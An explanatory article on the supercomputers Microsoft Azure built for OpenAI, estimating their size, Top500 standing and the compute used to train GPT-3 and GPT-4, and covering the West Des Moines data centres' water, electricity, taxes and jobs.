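# The supercomputers Microsoft Azure built for OpenAI, from the 2020 system to Eagle

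## The first machine: the 2019 agreement, the May 2020 announcement and GPT-3

Between 2019 and 2023 Microsoft built three generations of very large computing clusters for OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, to train its GPT language models and other models. The clusters were part of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business. Microsoft announced the first in May 2020, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the second. Part of the third, listed as Eagle, ranked third on the November 2023 Top500 list of the world's fastest computers. Microsoft has published few figures on any of the three, and outsiders have had to estimate much of the rest.

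### How a cluster trains a large model

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many arithmetic operations in parallel. That suits neural networks, because training one consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Data centres mount several GPUs in one server, or node, with ordinary processors (CPUs), memory and storage. The servers go into racks, and switches connect the servers and racks into a cluster, so that many independent servers work as a single supercomputer, as Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* puts it.

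Training a large model takes a cluster because a single chip has too little memory and would take too long. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They take up 350 gigabytes when stored at 16 bits each, or 700 gigabytes at 32 bits, which is the figure Lambda gives in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the V100, an Nvidia GPU from 2017 with at most 32 gigabytes of memory, so even at 16 bits the parameters alone would need eleven of them. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) gives the speed a V100 achieved when training GPT-3. At that speed, a single V100 would have needed about 400 years.

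Engineers split the work in two ways, both of which Microsoft explained in its May 2020 announcement. In data parallelism, the cluster holds several copies of the model and trains each on different text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on batches of 3.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words), so if there were a hundred copies, each would have processed 32,000 tokens per batch. After each batch, the cluster averages the copies' corrections to the parameters, which keeps the copies identical.

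Model parallelism spreads one copy of a model over many GPUs. GPT-3 computes its output in 96 successive layers, so eight servers could take twelve layers each and pass their results down the line. Engineers can also split a single layer by having each GPU do part of a large matrix multiplication. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) report that they split the model both ways and placed the pieces to minimize the data sent between servers.

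At 16 bits each, the corrections to 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes, as much as the parameters themselves, and the copies of the model have to exchange them after every batch. A server would need nearly five minutes to send that much over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Each GPU server in OpenAI's machine had 400 gigabits per second, which cuts the time to 7 seconds. Model parallelism reduces it further, since each server then sends only the corrections for its own part of the model. A whole batch took roughly 14 seconds if all 10,000 of the machine's GPUs worked on it, so even 7 seconds is a long wait. This is why the network matters about as much as the chips. Clusters of this kind mostly use InfiniBand, a high-speed network with very short delays that came out of scientific supercomputing, and Microsoft's *Bringing AI supercomputing to customers* (2020) names it as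 the network of the V100 clusters that Azure rented to the public.

### What the Top500 measures

The Top500 list appears every June and November. It grew out of an exercise for a small German conference in June 1993, according to TOP500 (2020). Owners who want a machine listed run High Performance Linpack (HPL), which times how long the machine takes to solve a huge system of linear equations. Solving *n* equations takes about ⅔*n*³ operations. HPC5, which the Italian oil company Eni installed in 2020, solved 5.75 million equations in about an hour, or about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations. The list ranks machines by Rmax, the speed they reach on this test. Rpeak is the theoretical maximum speed, which no machine reaches.

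Speeds on the list are in petaflop/s, or 10¹⁵ operations per second. (A teraflop/s is a thousandth of that and an exaflop/s a thousand times as much.) HPL requires 64-bit numbers (FP64) because scientific simulations need that precision. AI training can use 16-bit numbers (FP16), and a V100 reaches 125 teraflop/s at FP16 but only 7.8 at FP64. A rank on the Top500, the measure Microsoft chose, is therefore a poor guide to how fast a machine trains a language model.

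### The agreement and the announcement

In July 2019 Microsoft said that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Under the deal, OpenAI would license some of its technology to Microsoft and train and run its models on Azure, according to ETCentric's *Microsoft Announces Azure-Hosted OpenAI Supercomputer*. OpenAI also promised to make Microsoft its "preferred partner" if it came to sell products, according to The Register's *Microsoft claims it has spun up a top-five AI supercomputer* (2020). Microsoft agreed to build a supercomputer. Azure had nothing of the kind, and according to The Star's *Microsoft strung together tens of thousands of chips in a pricey supercomputer* (2023), Microsoft was unsure whether its cloud could hold something that big without breaking.

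Microsoft presented the machine on 19 May 2020 at Build, its annual developer conference. It had built the machine with OpenAI and exclusively for OpenAI. Microsoft said the system had 10,000 GPUs, more than 285,000 CPU cores and a network connection of 400 gigabits per second to each GPU server, and that it ranked in the top five of the Top500. Other customers could rent the same types of chip and network in smaller amounts. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, compared the project to Formula 1, where car makers develop technology that later appears in family cars.

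Microsoft had completed the machine late in 2019, according to AIwire (2020), months before the May announcement. That leaves about half a year for design and construction, unless the work began before the deal became public. That timing probably also explains why Microsoft's executives disagree about the machine's age. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps a public record of what Microsoft has disclosed about its AI supercomputers, quotes two talks from Build 2024 in which Scott dated the machine to 2020 and Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, dated it to 2019. Both can be right if Scott meant the year OpenAI started using it.

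Microsoft did not name the chip makers at the time. Industry sources told The Register that the machine had Nvidia V100s and AMD's second-generation Epyc processors, code-named Rome. A later slide by Russinovich, in *Inside Microsoft AI hardware innovation*, confirms the V100s, listing "10,000 V100 GPUs". The evidence for the AMD processors is weaker. Besides The Register's sources, there is a tweet from AMD that TechRadar took as a hint in *Is AMD inside Microsoft’s new OpenAI supercomputer?* Microsoft did not answer TechRadar's question.

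### Why so many CPU cores?

The announced figures work out to 28.5 CPU cores per GPU, a high ratio. HPC5 has 12, based on the two 24-core processors and four V100s that its builder, Dell Technologies, lists for each of the 1,820 servers. Summit, the American machine that led the Top500 in 2019, has about seven.

If each of OpenAI's GPU servers held eight V100s, a common design, there were 1,250 of these servers, and each would have needed 228 CPU cores to account for the system's total. AMD's largest Rome processor had 64 cores, so a server with two of them had at most 128. On these assumptions, the GPU servers held at most 160,000 cores, and the remaining 125,000 or so were in servers without GPUs. This is an inference from the ratio of CPU cores to GPUs, and Microsoft has never confirmed it.

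OpenAI would have had a use for the CPU cores. Much of its best-known work up to 2019 was in reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error, often in a game. CPUs typically run the game, and GPUs train the network that plays it. By The Register's count, OpenAI Five, a bot for the video game Dota 2, needed more than 128,000 CPU cores and only 256 GPUs, or about 500 cores per GPU. A machine that OpenAI helped to specify in 2019 may well have had to support both reinforcement learning and language models, which need far fewer CPUs.

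This inference might not hold if Microsoft's 285,000 cores were virtual. Cloud companies often count virtual cores, and a modern processor offers two for each physical core. The machine would then have had about 142,500 physical cores, or 114 per GPU server, few enough to fit alongside the GPUs.

### Was it in the top five?

Microsoft never submitted an HPL result. It told The Register that it could not give the benchmark speed, "only that it would rank among the top five", and in 2024 Russinovich still spoke of a submission as hypothetical ("if we'd submitted it", in Lockwood's transcript). Checking the top-five claim therefore requires an estimate of the machine's HPL speed.

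Some early estimates of the machine's speed used the wrong column of the TOP500 list. ETCentric, citing VentureBeat, put it between 38.7 and 100.7 petaflop/s, and The Register used nearly the same bounds. Those are the Rpeak figures for Frontera in Texas, then ranked fifth, and China's Tianhe-2A, then fourth. The list ranks machines by Rmax, and a machine taking fifth place would have had an Rmax between 23.5 and 61.4 petaflop/s.

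The simplest estimate starts from the chip's peak speed. Ten thousand V100s at 7.8 teraflop/s each have a combined FP64 peak of 78 petaflop/s. According to TOP500's *HPC5* entry, HPC5 reached 35.45 petaflop/s out of a peak of 51.72, an efficiency of 69%. At that efficiency, OpenAI's machine would reach about 53 petaflop/s.

One can also scale up from the speed per GPU that other V100 machines achieved, rather than from the theoretical peak. Besides HPC5, these machines include Summit and its sibling Sierra, whose node counts and speeds are in TOP500's *June 2020* list.

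| Machine | V100s | Rmax (petaflop/s) | Rmax per V100 (teraflop/s) | Scaled to 10,000 V100s (petaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPC5 | 7,280 | 35.45 | 4.87 | 48.7 |
| Sierra | 17,280 | 94.64 | 5.48 | 54.8 |
| Summit | 26,136 | 148.60 | 5.69 | 56.9 |

The estimates all fall between 49 and 57 petaflop/s. That would have put the machine fifth on the November 2019 TOP500 list, the current one at the time of the announcement, behind Tianhe-2A at 61.4 petaflop/s and more than twice as fast as Frontera at 23.5. The claim would hold even with a poor HPL run, since 30% of peak would have been enough to beat Frontera.

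The claim probably fails on the next TOP500 list, published on 22 June 2020, less than five weeks after Build. Japan's new Fugaku entered in first place with 415.5 petaflop/s, moving Tianhe-2A from fourth to fifth. OpenAI's machine would have come sixth, just ahead of HPC5, which was also new. To place fifth, it would have needed to reach 79% of its GPUs' peak performance, but Summit reached only 74% and Sierra 75%. The spare CPU cores might in principle have added several petaflop/s, but HPL normally divides the problem into equal shares, so servers without GPUs would have slowed down the others.

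So the machine was very likely in the top five when Microsoft said it was, but only in fifth place and only for a few weeks. The ranking covers only machines whose owners choose to submit results, as Microsoft acknowledged with the words "publicly disclosed".

### GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3 later the same month. In their only sentence on the hardware, Brown and colleagues say they trained all their models, GPT-3 and seven smaller ones, using V100s "on part of a high-bandwidth cluster provided by Microsoft". They do not identify the cluster, but in August Microsoft wrote that OpenAI had used the top-five supercomputer for GPT-3.

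Training took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, a figure that *Carbontracker* (2020), a paper on the energy use of machine learning, takes from Brown and colleagues. A calculation from the model's size and training data gives nearly the same figure. Training requires about six operations per parameter for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, happen when the model makes its prediction, and the other four when the training program works back through the layers to find the corrections. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion is 3.15 × 10²³. That is about 2,500 times as many operations as HPC5's HPL run, though at lower precision.

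How long would this take on the whole machine? At the full FP16 speed of 125 teraflop/s per chip, 10,000 V100s deliver 1.25 exaflop/s and would finish in under three days. Real training runs come nowhere near that, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. OpenAI measured 24.6 teraflop/s per V100 on GPT-3, as Patterson and colleagues report, which is a utilisation of about 20%. At that rate:

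3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (10,000 × 24.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.28 million seconds ≈ 14.8 days

The real duration of the run is not public. Patterson and colleagues also give 14.8 days, next to 10,000 chips, but this figure more likely comes from the same division than from the actual run. Their list of what OpenAI measured for them includes the speed and power draw of the V100s, the total operations and the data centre's overhead, but not the duration or the number of chips. Brown and colleagues also wrote that they used "part of" a cluster. With half the GPUs, the run would have taken about a month, and with a quarter of them, about two months.

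The estimate depends heavily on utilisation. *Carbontracker* assumed that the chips ran at full speed and arrived at 310 GPUs for 90 days, or about 28,000 GPU-days. At the speed OpenAI measured, the total is 148,000 GPU-days, more than five times as many.

The energy estimate is more reliable than the time estimate, because half as many GPUs running twice as long would use about the same energy. Patterson and colleagues estimated 1,287 megawatt-hours, based on a measured 330 watts per V100 (including its share of the server) plus 10% for cooling and other overheads. At that rate, all 10,000 GPUs running together would draw about 3.6 megawatts, including overheads. Their emissions estimate of 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent is less reliable, because it assumes average American electricity and the location of the 2020 machine is uncertain.

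## The second machine: the A100 cluster that trained GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. By the usual outside estimate, training it took almost 70 times as many operations as training GPT-3. At the speed OpenAI got from its V100s, the 2020 machine would have needed nearly three years to do this. Microsoft built the second machine from A100s, the next generation of Nvidia GPU. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another language model developed with A100s, gives the chip's peak speed at FP16 as 312 teraflop/s, two and a half times that of a V100.

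### What Microsoft and OpenAI have disclosed

At Build 2024, Scott said that in 2022 Microsoft had delivered the system that trained GPT-4. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had said in May 2023 that it was in Iowa. Microsoft's 2023 article on West Des Moines, *How a small city in Iowa became an epicenter for advancing AI*, describes a custom supercomputer for OpenAI that Microsoft ranks "among the largest and most powerful in the world".

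Neither company has published the machine's size. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds the hardware and the training compute, citing competition and safety.

They have not given an exact date either, but a few remarks narrow it down. In March 2023 Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, told Bloomberg that work on the machine had started "a couple of years ago", so around 2021. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it wrote that it had trained the previous model, GPT-3.5, as a test run of the new system. It released the first GPT-3.5 models in March 2022, so at least part of the machine must have been running by the first weeks of that year. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. If the run took 90 to 100 days, as outsiders estimate, it began around May.

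Microsoft has never said outright where the 2020 machine was, but it hints that it was also in Iowa. According to Microsoft's article, the buildings for a supercomputer in Iowa were ready when the partnership began in 2019, and the two companies then started developing a custom system there. The article also cites Katie Mayer, who manages the partnership at OpenAI, as saying that their joint supercomputing work began in Iowa, which would be an odd thing to say if the first machine had been somewhere else.

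### Running tens of thousands of GPUs as one machine

The best accounts of the engineering are Microsoft's own and a Bloomberg article that TechCentral republished, both dated 13 March 2023, the day before GPT-4 came out. Nidhi Chappell, who managed Azure's supercomputing products, told Microsoft's writer that the hard part was running "literally tens of thousands" of GPUs in one place on one InfiniBand network. The companies that made the GPUs and the network equipment had never tested them at that scale. Microsoft gradually added GPUs and extended the network while monitoring the effect on the cooling and power systems.

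Most of the difficulties come from the allreduce, the exchange of corrections after each batch. No GPU can start on the next batch until the exchange is complete, so one slow server delays all the others.

A training run strains the power supply because all the servers start at once, whereas in an ordinary cloud data centre customers' servers are busy at different times and the load on each circuit evens out. Guthrie compared the effect to switching on a microwave, a toaster and a vacuum cleaner in the same kitchen. To prevent outages, Microsoft changed how it positioned servers in the racks and planned where the power supplies went. It also had to provide batteries, backup generators and enough cooling for the cluster. Azure cools its data centres with outside air where the climate allows it and by evaporating water where it does not.

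Guthrie would not give Bloomberg a price but said it was "probably larger" than several hundred million dollars. By then Microsoft was also using the same resources for its own models, including the Bing chatbot. It was also selling the design, which Guthrie said "started off as a custom thing," to other customers.

### When parts fail

Chappell said the network had to hold up "for weeks on end", but neither account explains what happened when something broke. The standard way to handle failures at the time is well known. Patel and Nishball (2024), of the chip and data-centre research firm SemiAnalysis, describe it in some detail in *100,000 H100 Clusters*.

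The cluster pauses at intervals, often every 100 batches, to save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's parameters and the running statistics that the training program uses to adjust them. For GPT-4, which Patel and Nishball put at 1.8 trillion parameters, a checkpoint could take up 10.8 terabytes. When a GPU or a network link fails, the operators swap in a spare server that is already switched on and resume from the last checkpoint, losing up to 99 batches of work. The broken server may need a technician, and the repair can take hours to days.

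In a faster method, the spare server copies what it needs from the memory of other GPUs, and the run loses at most one batch. Most leading AI companies did this by 2024. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI was already doing it in 2022.

Patel and Nishball assume that each GPU's network link lasts five years on average. At that rate, a run like GPT-4's, with 25,000 links, would have a link fail every 105 minutes, or about 1,300 times in 95 days. This is only a rough guide because their assumption concerns the faster links of the H100 generation, but it shows why recovering from failures matters so much.

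*GPT-4 Tokens*, an online repost of figures credited to SemiAnalysis, attributes much of the lost GPU time to "an absurd number of failures." OpenAI called the GPT-4 run "unprecedentedly stable" by its own standards. These statements may well be compatible, because OpenAI was writing mainly about how predictably the model improved, and a model can improve predictably even when operators constantly have to restart the hardware.

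### How many GPUs, and for how long?

Nearly all the numbers in circulation come from SemiAnalysis. Patel and Wong (2023) published *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* there in July 2023, with details of GPT-4 that they had gathered "from many sources", none of which they named. Only paying subscribers had access to the hardware figures, but reposts soon spread them. According to the version in *GPT-4 Tokens*, OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, performing about 2.15 × 10²⁵ operations at 32% to 36% utilisation.

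A year later, Patel and Nishball gave the same duration and number of operations, but only about 20,000 A100s. They did not explain the change.

Do these figures fit together? Running flat out for 95 days, 25,000 A100s could perform:

25,000 × 312 × 10¹² × 95 × 86,400 ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations

The estimated 2.15 × 10²⁵ is 34% of that. The same calculation for both GPU counts and both ends of the range of days gives:

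| A100s | Days | Operations at full speed | Utilisation needed for 2.15 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 90 | 4.9 × 10²⁵ | 44% |
| 20,000 | 100 | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | 40% |
| 25,000 | 90 | 6.1 × 10²⁵ | 35% |
| 25,000 | 100 | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | 32% |

So the 2023 figures are consistent with each other, but this is weaker support than it looks, because someone may have calculated the utilisation from the other three numbers. A more useful test is whether the utilisation is realistic. OpenAI got about 20% on GPT-3, and *EngGPT2* assumes 21% for the main phase of a run on up to 512 A100s. Patel and Nishball report that by 2024 the leading companies reached 40% at 16 bits on very large runs with H100s. A figure in the low or middle thirties seems reasonable for 2022, while 40% to 44% would have been very good. This slightly favours 25,000 GPUs. Alternatively, the cluster may have had 25,000 GPUs, with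 about 20,000 of them working on GPT-4 at any one time.

The reposted figures on how OpenAI divided up the model allow another check. According to them, OpenAI split each layer across the eight GPUs of one server, where the connections are fastest, and spread the layers over 15 such groups. One copy of the model takes up 120 GPUs, so 25,000 GPUs have room for 208 copies. At 16 bits each, 1.8 trillion parameters occupy 3.6 terabytes, or 30 gigabytes per GPU. The smaller version of the A100 has 40 gigabytes, so the parameters fit, with little room for anything else.

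Later publications with matching figures probably repeat this estimate rather than independently confirm it. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) puts GPT-4's training at 57 million GPU-hours, based on the research organisation Epoch AI's database of AI models. That is exactly 25,000 GPUs running for 95 days, the middle of SemiAnalysis's range. Lee (2025) also uses Epoch AI's data and gives the same range of 90 to 100 days in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*.

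SemiAnalysis returned to the cluster in November 2025 and examined its site in *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025) believe that the Iowa cluster has about 25,000 A100s in two halls of a single building, with about 19 megawatts of power. That works out to 760 watts per GPU, a plausible amount for an A100 with its share of the server and the network. Lockwood, who also follows these sites closely, disagrees about how much space the machine took and has written that it filled its whole building.

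Microsoft's figure of "tens of thousands" of GPUs rules out a much smaller machine, and the arithmetic is sound. But the only evidence for choosing between 20,000 and 25,000 GPUs comes from one firm, which relied on unnamed sources.

### Voyager was a different machine

Voyager, an Azure system that entered the Top500 in tenth place in November 2021, was far too small to be the machine that trained GPT-4, although it used A100s and the date is about right.

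TOP500 lists *Voyager-EUS2* with 253,440 cores. It counts the processing units inside each GPU as cores, and an A100 has 108 of them. A Voyager server has eight A100s and two 48-core processors, or 960 cores in total, so 253,440 cores correspond to 264 servers with 2,112 GPUs. That is about a twelfth of the estimated number of GPUs in the GPT-4 machine. At the same utilisation, Voyager would have needed about three years to train GPT-4.

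The name is also evidence against an Iowa location, since "EUS2" looks like an abbreviation of East US 2, an Azure region in Virginia. Any Azure customer could rent servers of the same type.

Microsoft never submitted an HPL result for the GPT-4 machine, but Voyager's result suggests how it might have ranked. Voyager reached 30.05 petaflop/s, or 14.2 teraflop/s per GPU. At that rate, 25,000 A100s would reach about 356 petaflop/s, more than twice the speed of Summit, then second on the TOP500 list.

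### The racks on eBay

In October 2026 the dealer Core 4 Solutions listed a large A100 cluster on eBay for $59.7 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. The listing covered 300 decommissioned racks with 9,600 A100s and 4,200 AMD Rome processors. ServerNews' *На eBay выставили б/у суперкомпьютер за $60 миллионов* (2026), a Russian trade report, adds that each rack has four servers with eight 40-gigabyte A100s each, plus three management servers without GPUs. It estimates that the GPUs, processors and memory are worth about $28 million, less than half the asking price.

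Lockwood counts 2,400 servers and 19,200 GPUs, twice as many. But the listing text that Lockwood copied gives 1,200 servers, the same number as Tom's Hardware. There may have been a second listing, or Lockwood may be mistaken. Lockwood also cites an article from the dealer's parent company about a fleet of 21,000 A100s from a "hyperscaler", an operator of very large data centres, so the 300 racks could be part of a bigger sale.

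Lockwood has good reason to think the racks came from Microsoft. The parts list includes a card called A2010 or Longs Peak, which Lockwood identifies as an Azure network card. Microsoft designs these cards for its own cloud, and another company would have little reason to install them. But the card does not show that OpenAI used the racks, because Azure rented A100 servers to many other customers.

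The case for Iowa is much weaker. Lockwood suggests it because the dealer's warehouse is in Minnesota, the next state to the north. That is some evidence, since nobody would want to move 300 racks further than necessary. But Core 4 Solutions' *Meet Core 4* advertises an "extensive network of warehouses and resellers" and customers in 194 countries, and a dealer like that could have bought the racks almost anywhere.

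The processors are another possible clue to a link with OpenAI, though Lockwood does not mention them. Together they have 268,800 cores, or 28 for each GPU, almost the same unusually high ratio as in the 2020 machine. The surplus cores in the eBay racks are in servers without GPUs, as they probably were in the 2020 machine. Microsoft may have reused the layout it had developed for OpenAI with newer GPUs. That would make a link to OpenAI more likely, although Microsoft could have used the same layout for other customers. It has no bearing on whether the racks were in Iowa. If the racks did belong to the GPT-4 machine, the 9,600 GPUs in the listing would be well under half of its total.

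## West Des Moines: water, power and the city

Microsoft chose West Des Moines, a city of about 70,000 people next to Iowa's capital, more than a decade before its deal with OpenAI. It announced its first data centre there in 2008 and opened it in 2012. Microsoft says it chose the city for its available land, skilled workforce, large fibre-optic network and reliable, renewable electricity. CIO's *Microsoft’s Iowa data center cluster to reach 3.2M square feet* (2016) put the state's industrial electricity rate at 5.71 cents per kilowatt-hour, near the lowest in the country. Iowa had also agreed to incentives on electricity, computer equipment and cooling towers, according to *Microsoft unveils fifth data center for 500M* (2008).

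These reasons apply to any large data centre, but especially to one used for AI training. Training does not have to happen near the model's users, so it can be done wherever power is cheap and the air is cool.

### Cooling with air and water

For most of the year, Microsoft cools its West Des Moines servers with outside air. When the temperature rises above 85°F (about 29.4°C), the system adds water, which cools the air as it evaporates, a method Microsoft calls direct evaporative cooling. The water circulates two to five times, and what hasn't evaporated usually goes to the local wastewater plant, according to Microsoft's fact sheet on Iowa (2025). Microsoft said in 2023 that the Iowa site needed water for less than 10% of the year, and in 2025 for less than 15%, without explaining the change.

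This cooling takes little water over a whole year. Microsoft's *Iowa, USA* (2023) gives an average of 0.19 litres per kilowatt-hour for 2022. According to Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026), the Phoenix data centres took in more than eight times as much water per kilowatt-hour as those around Des Moines in the year to June 2025. But the Iowa data centres use nearly all their cooling water in the warm months, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 from about May to August.

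### What the July 2022 figure covers

The best-known figure for the data centres' water use comes from an Associated Press investigation, O'Brien and Fingerhut's *Artificial intelligence technology behind ChatGPT was built in Iowa* (2023). In July 2022, the month before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, Microsoft pumped about 11.5 million gallons (44 million litres) of water into its data centres in the city. That was about 6% of the district's water use, which includes the residents' supply. Both figures come from the local utility, West Des Moines Water Works.

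This figure covers all of Microsoft's data centres in the city, which also served other Azure customers, and only one month of a training run that lasted about three, so it is not the amount of water it took to train GPT-4. It includes water that went on to the wastewater plant and excludes any water that power stations used to generate the electricity.

July 2022 was also far from typical. Microsoft's five campuses used 68.5 million gallons in all of 2024, or 2.62% of the utility's total, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *An Iowa City With Five Microsoft Data Center Complexes Reveals What Wisconsin* (2025). That averages 5.7 million gallons a month, half the July 2022 figure. They used 48.8 million gallons from January to September 2025, according to Business Record's *Energy, water use under close watch as data centers expand in Iowa*.

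The July figure does show the summer peak, which was the utility's main concern. A water utility needs enough wells, pipes and treatment capacity for its busiest days, even if a customer uses little in winter. In a 2022 document quoted by O'Brien and Fingerhut, the utility said that it and the city "will only consider future data center projects" from Microsoft that could "significantly reduce peak water usage". Microsoft's agreement with the utility allows the company to use up to 5 million gallons a day, more than 13 times its daily average in July 2022.

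Microsoft has paid for about $25 million of improvements to the water system, including a 2-million-gallon tank and a well to store treated water underground in winter for use in summer. The well could hold up to 300 million gallons, according to Iowa Public Radio's *A lawn watering ban in the Des Moines area brings treatment capacity* (2025), more than four times what Microsoft used in 2024.

In June 2025 the regional utility imposed its first ban on watering lawns. Christina Murphy, who runs West Des Moines Water Works, said the data centres were not to blame. High nitrate levels in the rivers had limited how much water the region could treat, and data centres took 2% to 7% of the city's water while lawns took 40%. Murphy's utility benefits from Microsoft's money, but the figures support her argument. The ban saved much more water than shutting down every data centre would have, cutting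 the city's daily use from 12.6 million gallons to about 7.8 million within days, as Axios' *Data centers are not to blame for central Iowa water crisis* (2025) reported.

Microsoft has been among the city's three largest water users for the last five years, according to Axios' *The three largest water users in West Des Moines* (2026). According to Central Iowa Water Works (2026), the nitrate problem returned in 2026, and the region lifted its last restrictions on 27 July, after 193 days of nitrate removal.

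### The worldwide rise

O'Brien and Fingerhut also reported that Microsoft's worldwide water consumption rose 34% from 2021 to 2022, to nearly 1.7 billion gallons. Shaolei Ren, a researcher at the University of California, Riverside, told them most of the growth was due to AI, including the partnership with OpenAI.

Microsoft has since revised its figures, which now show a much smaller rise. The 2026 fact sheet lists 4,794 million litres for fiscal 2021 and 5,329 million for fiscal 2022, an increase of 11%. Consumption in North America fell by 3%, so the growth came from other regions. Fiscal 2022 also ended on 30 June, before the July peak in Iowa. The revised figures therefore give little reason to link that year's rise to GPT-4. However, they are partly estimates, and Microsoft's accountants reviewed only the 2025 data. By fiscal 2025, worldwide consumption had reached 8,170 million litres,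 53% more than in fiscal 2022.

### How much electricity did GPT-4 take?

Neither company has published this, but the estimates of the machine's size allow a rough calculation. It takes four assumptions:

- OpenAI used 25,000 A100s.
- The run lasted 95 days.
- Each GPU, with its share of the other hardware, drew 760 watts, as SemiAnalysis's estimate of 19 megawatts implies.
- Cooling and other overheads added 16%, Microsoft's average for its Iowa data centres in 2022.

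25,000 × 95 × 24 hours × 0.76 kilowatts × 1.16 ≈ 50 million kilowatt-hours

The result, 50 gigawatt-hours, is probably too high, because a cluster rarely draws all the power available to it. If 20,000 GPUs ran for 90 days at 500 watts each (an A100 alone can draw 400), the total would be 25 gigawatt-hours. Both estimates cover only the final training run, not earlier experiments or the manufacture of the hardware. They imply that GPT-4 would have needed 20 to 40 times as much electricity as GPT-3, for almost 70 times as many operations. At Iowa's 2016 industrial rate, the electricity would have cost between $1.4 million and $2.9 million, a small fraction of the several hundred million dollars the machine cost.

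The cluster's share of the July cooling water should be close to its share of the electricity, since nearly all the electricity turns into heat. Including overheads, the cluster drew up to 22 megawatts. Microsoft's Des Moines data centres averaged 246 megawatts in fiscal 2025, but there is no public figure for 2022. If their use grew at the same rate as Microsoft's electricity use across North America, they averaged about 145 megawatts in mid-2022. The supercomputer would then have accounted for about 15% of the July water, or 1.7 million gallons, just under 1% of the district's total. Its share was larger if the Iowa site grew faster, which is quite possible with two new campuses.

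### Renewable on paper and hour by hour

Microsoft says it matches 100% of the electricity its Iowa data centres use with renewable energy. This means that over a year it contracts for as much wind, solar and hydro power as it consumes. The servers still run on whatever the grid is supplying at the time. A training run needs roughly constant power day and night for months, but wind and solar output varies. On a still night in July, coal and gas plants may supply much of the electricity, which Microsoft can offset in its annual accounts with extra wind power from a windy week in April.

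Microsoft has treated these as separate goals. *Iowa, USA* lists a target of 100% renewable energy by 2025 and a 2030 target of buying zero-carbon energy to match all of the company's consumption "100 percent of the time".

Reported emissions depend heavily on the accounting method. For its purchased energy in North America in fiscal 2022, Microsoft reports 3.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent based on the local grids, and 30 tonnes after counting its renewable contracts. The first figure works out to an average of about 0.31 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, training GPT-4 caused roughly 8,000 to 16,000 tonnes of emissions, though Iowa's grid may have been cleaner or dirtier than the average.

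Iowa now needs more generating capacity, partly because of data centres. MidAmerican Energy, one of the state's largest utilities, plans 800 megawatts of solar power and has proposed a 518-megawatt gas plant, according to Business Record. A group of Iowa scientists has called for wind and solar instead of new gas plants and more coal, as Cramer (2026) reports in *Scientists warn rising energy demand from data centers puts Iowa at a*.

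### Roads, taxes and jobs

The city built roads and utilities for the data centres and is recovering the cost through Microsoft's property taxes. City officials valued this work at about $182 million in 2023 and at more than $200 million by 2025. Under this method, called tax increment financing, the extra property tax from new buildings within a boundary set by the city pays for the infrastructure. The work includes a fibre network for homes and businesses and an 8.5-mile extension of a main road, and it opened about 4,500 acres to development.

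Mayor Russ Trimble told a writer for Microsoft that the city would have struggled to pay for this infrastructure otherwise. A local school district also improved two schools without raising its tax levy. The drawback is that the city depends on one company, whose data centres make up over 10% of the city's tax base. Ryan Moffatt, the city's development director, told Wisconsin Public Radio that the city would feel the loss if the data centres "did go dark".

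Microsoft's Iowa data centres provide few permanent jobs for the money invested. They had about 300 full-time employees in 2023, 348 people in April 2024 and about 540 in October 2025. Microsoft (2024) projected 752 by the end of 2026, including contractors. Wisconsin Public Radio reports an estimated investment of $5 billion to $6 billion, or roughly $10 million for each of the 540 jobs. Construction brings more jobs, with over 1,660 expected at the peak. Some neighbours have complained about the sites. Margaret VanGinkel, who lives across the street from one campus, described nine years of noise from construction trucks. David Roach, whose family has farmed nearby for a century, objected to a glow in the night sky "like a small city".

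### New promises and new buildings

In January 2026 Microsoft made five promises to the American communities where it has data centres. *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) commits the company to paying electricity rates high enough to cover its costs, replenishing more water than it withdraws in the same water districts, and supporting local jobs, public services and AI training. The environmental group Stand.earth (2026) criticised the plan for leaving out renewable energy. The electricity promise does mostly concern who pays for new power supplies, much more than how the power is generated.

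Microsoft also promised to publish water use by region. The first figures show that its Des Moines data centres withdrew 264 million litres in fiscal 2025, while its local projects replenished 122 million, or 46%. That year ended before Microsoft made the promise, so the shortfall is a baseline rather than a broken commitment. Two Microsoft executives, Priest and Solomon, wrote in *Inside Microsoft’s two-decade push to cut water intensity while scaling for growth* that the company replenished more water than it withdrew worldwide. One of its Iowa projects restores wetlands upstream of Des Moines to reduce nutrient runoff, according to Microsoft's *Building Community-First Infrastructure* (2026). That could help with the nitrates that led to the lawn-watering ban, whereas using less cooling water would not.

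The city allowed a sixth campus after Microsoft upgraded its cooling design. In the new system, liquid carries heat away from the chips in a closed loop, so none of it evaporates. In January 2026 the city council approved the last building at the Ginger East campus, and another building at the nearby Ginger West will also use the new cooling, according to an Axios report reposted by The Water Network. Microsoft expects to finish Ginger East by mid-2028, according to its *Ginger East datacenter construction update*.

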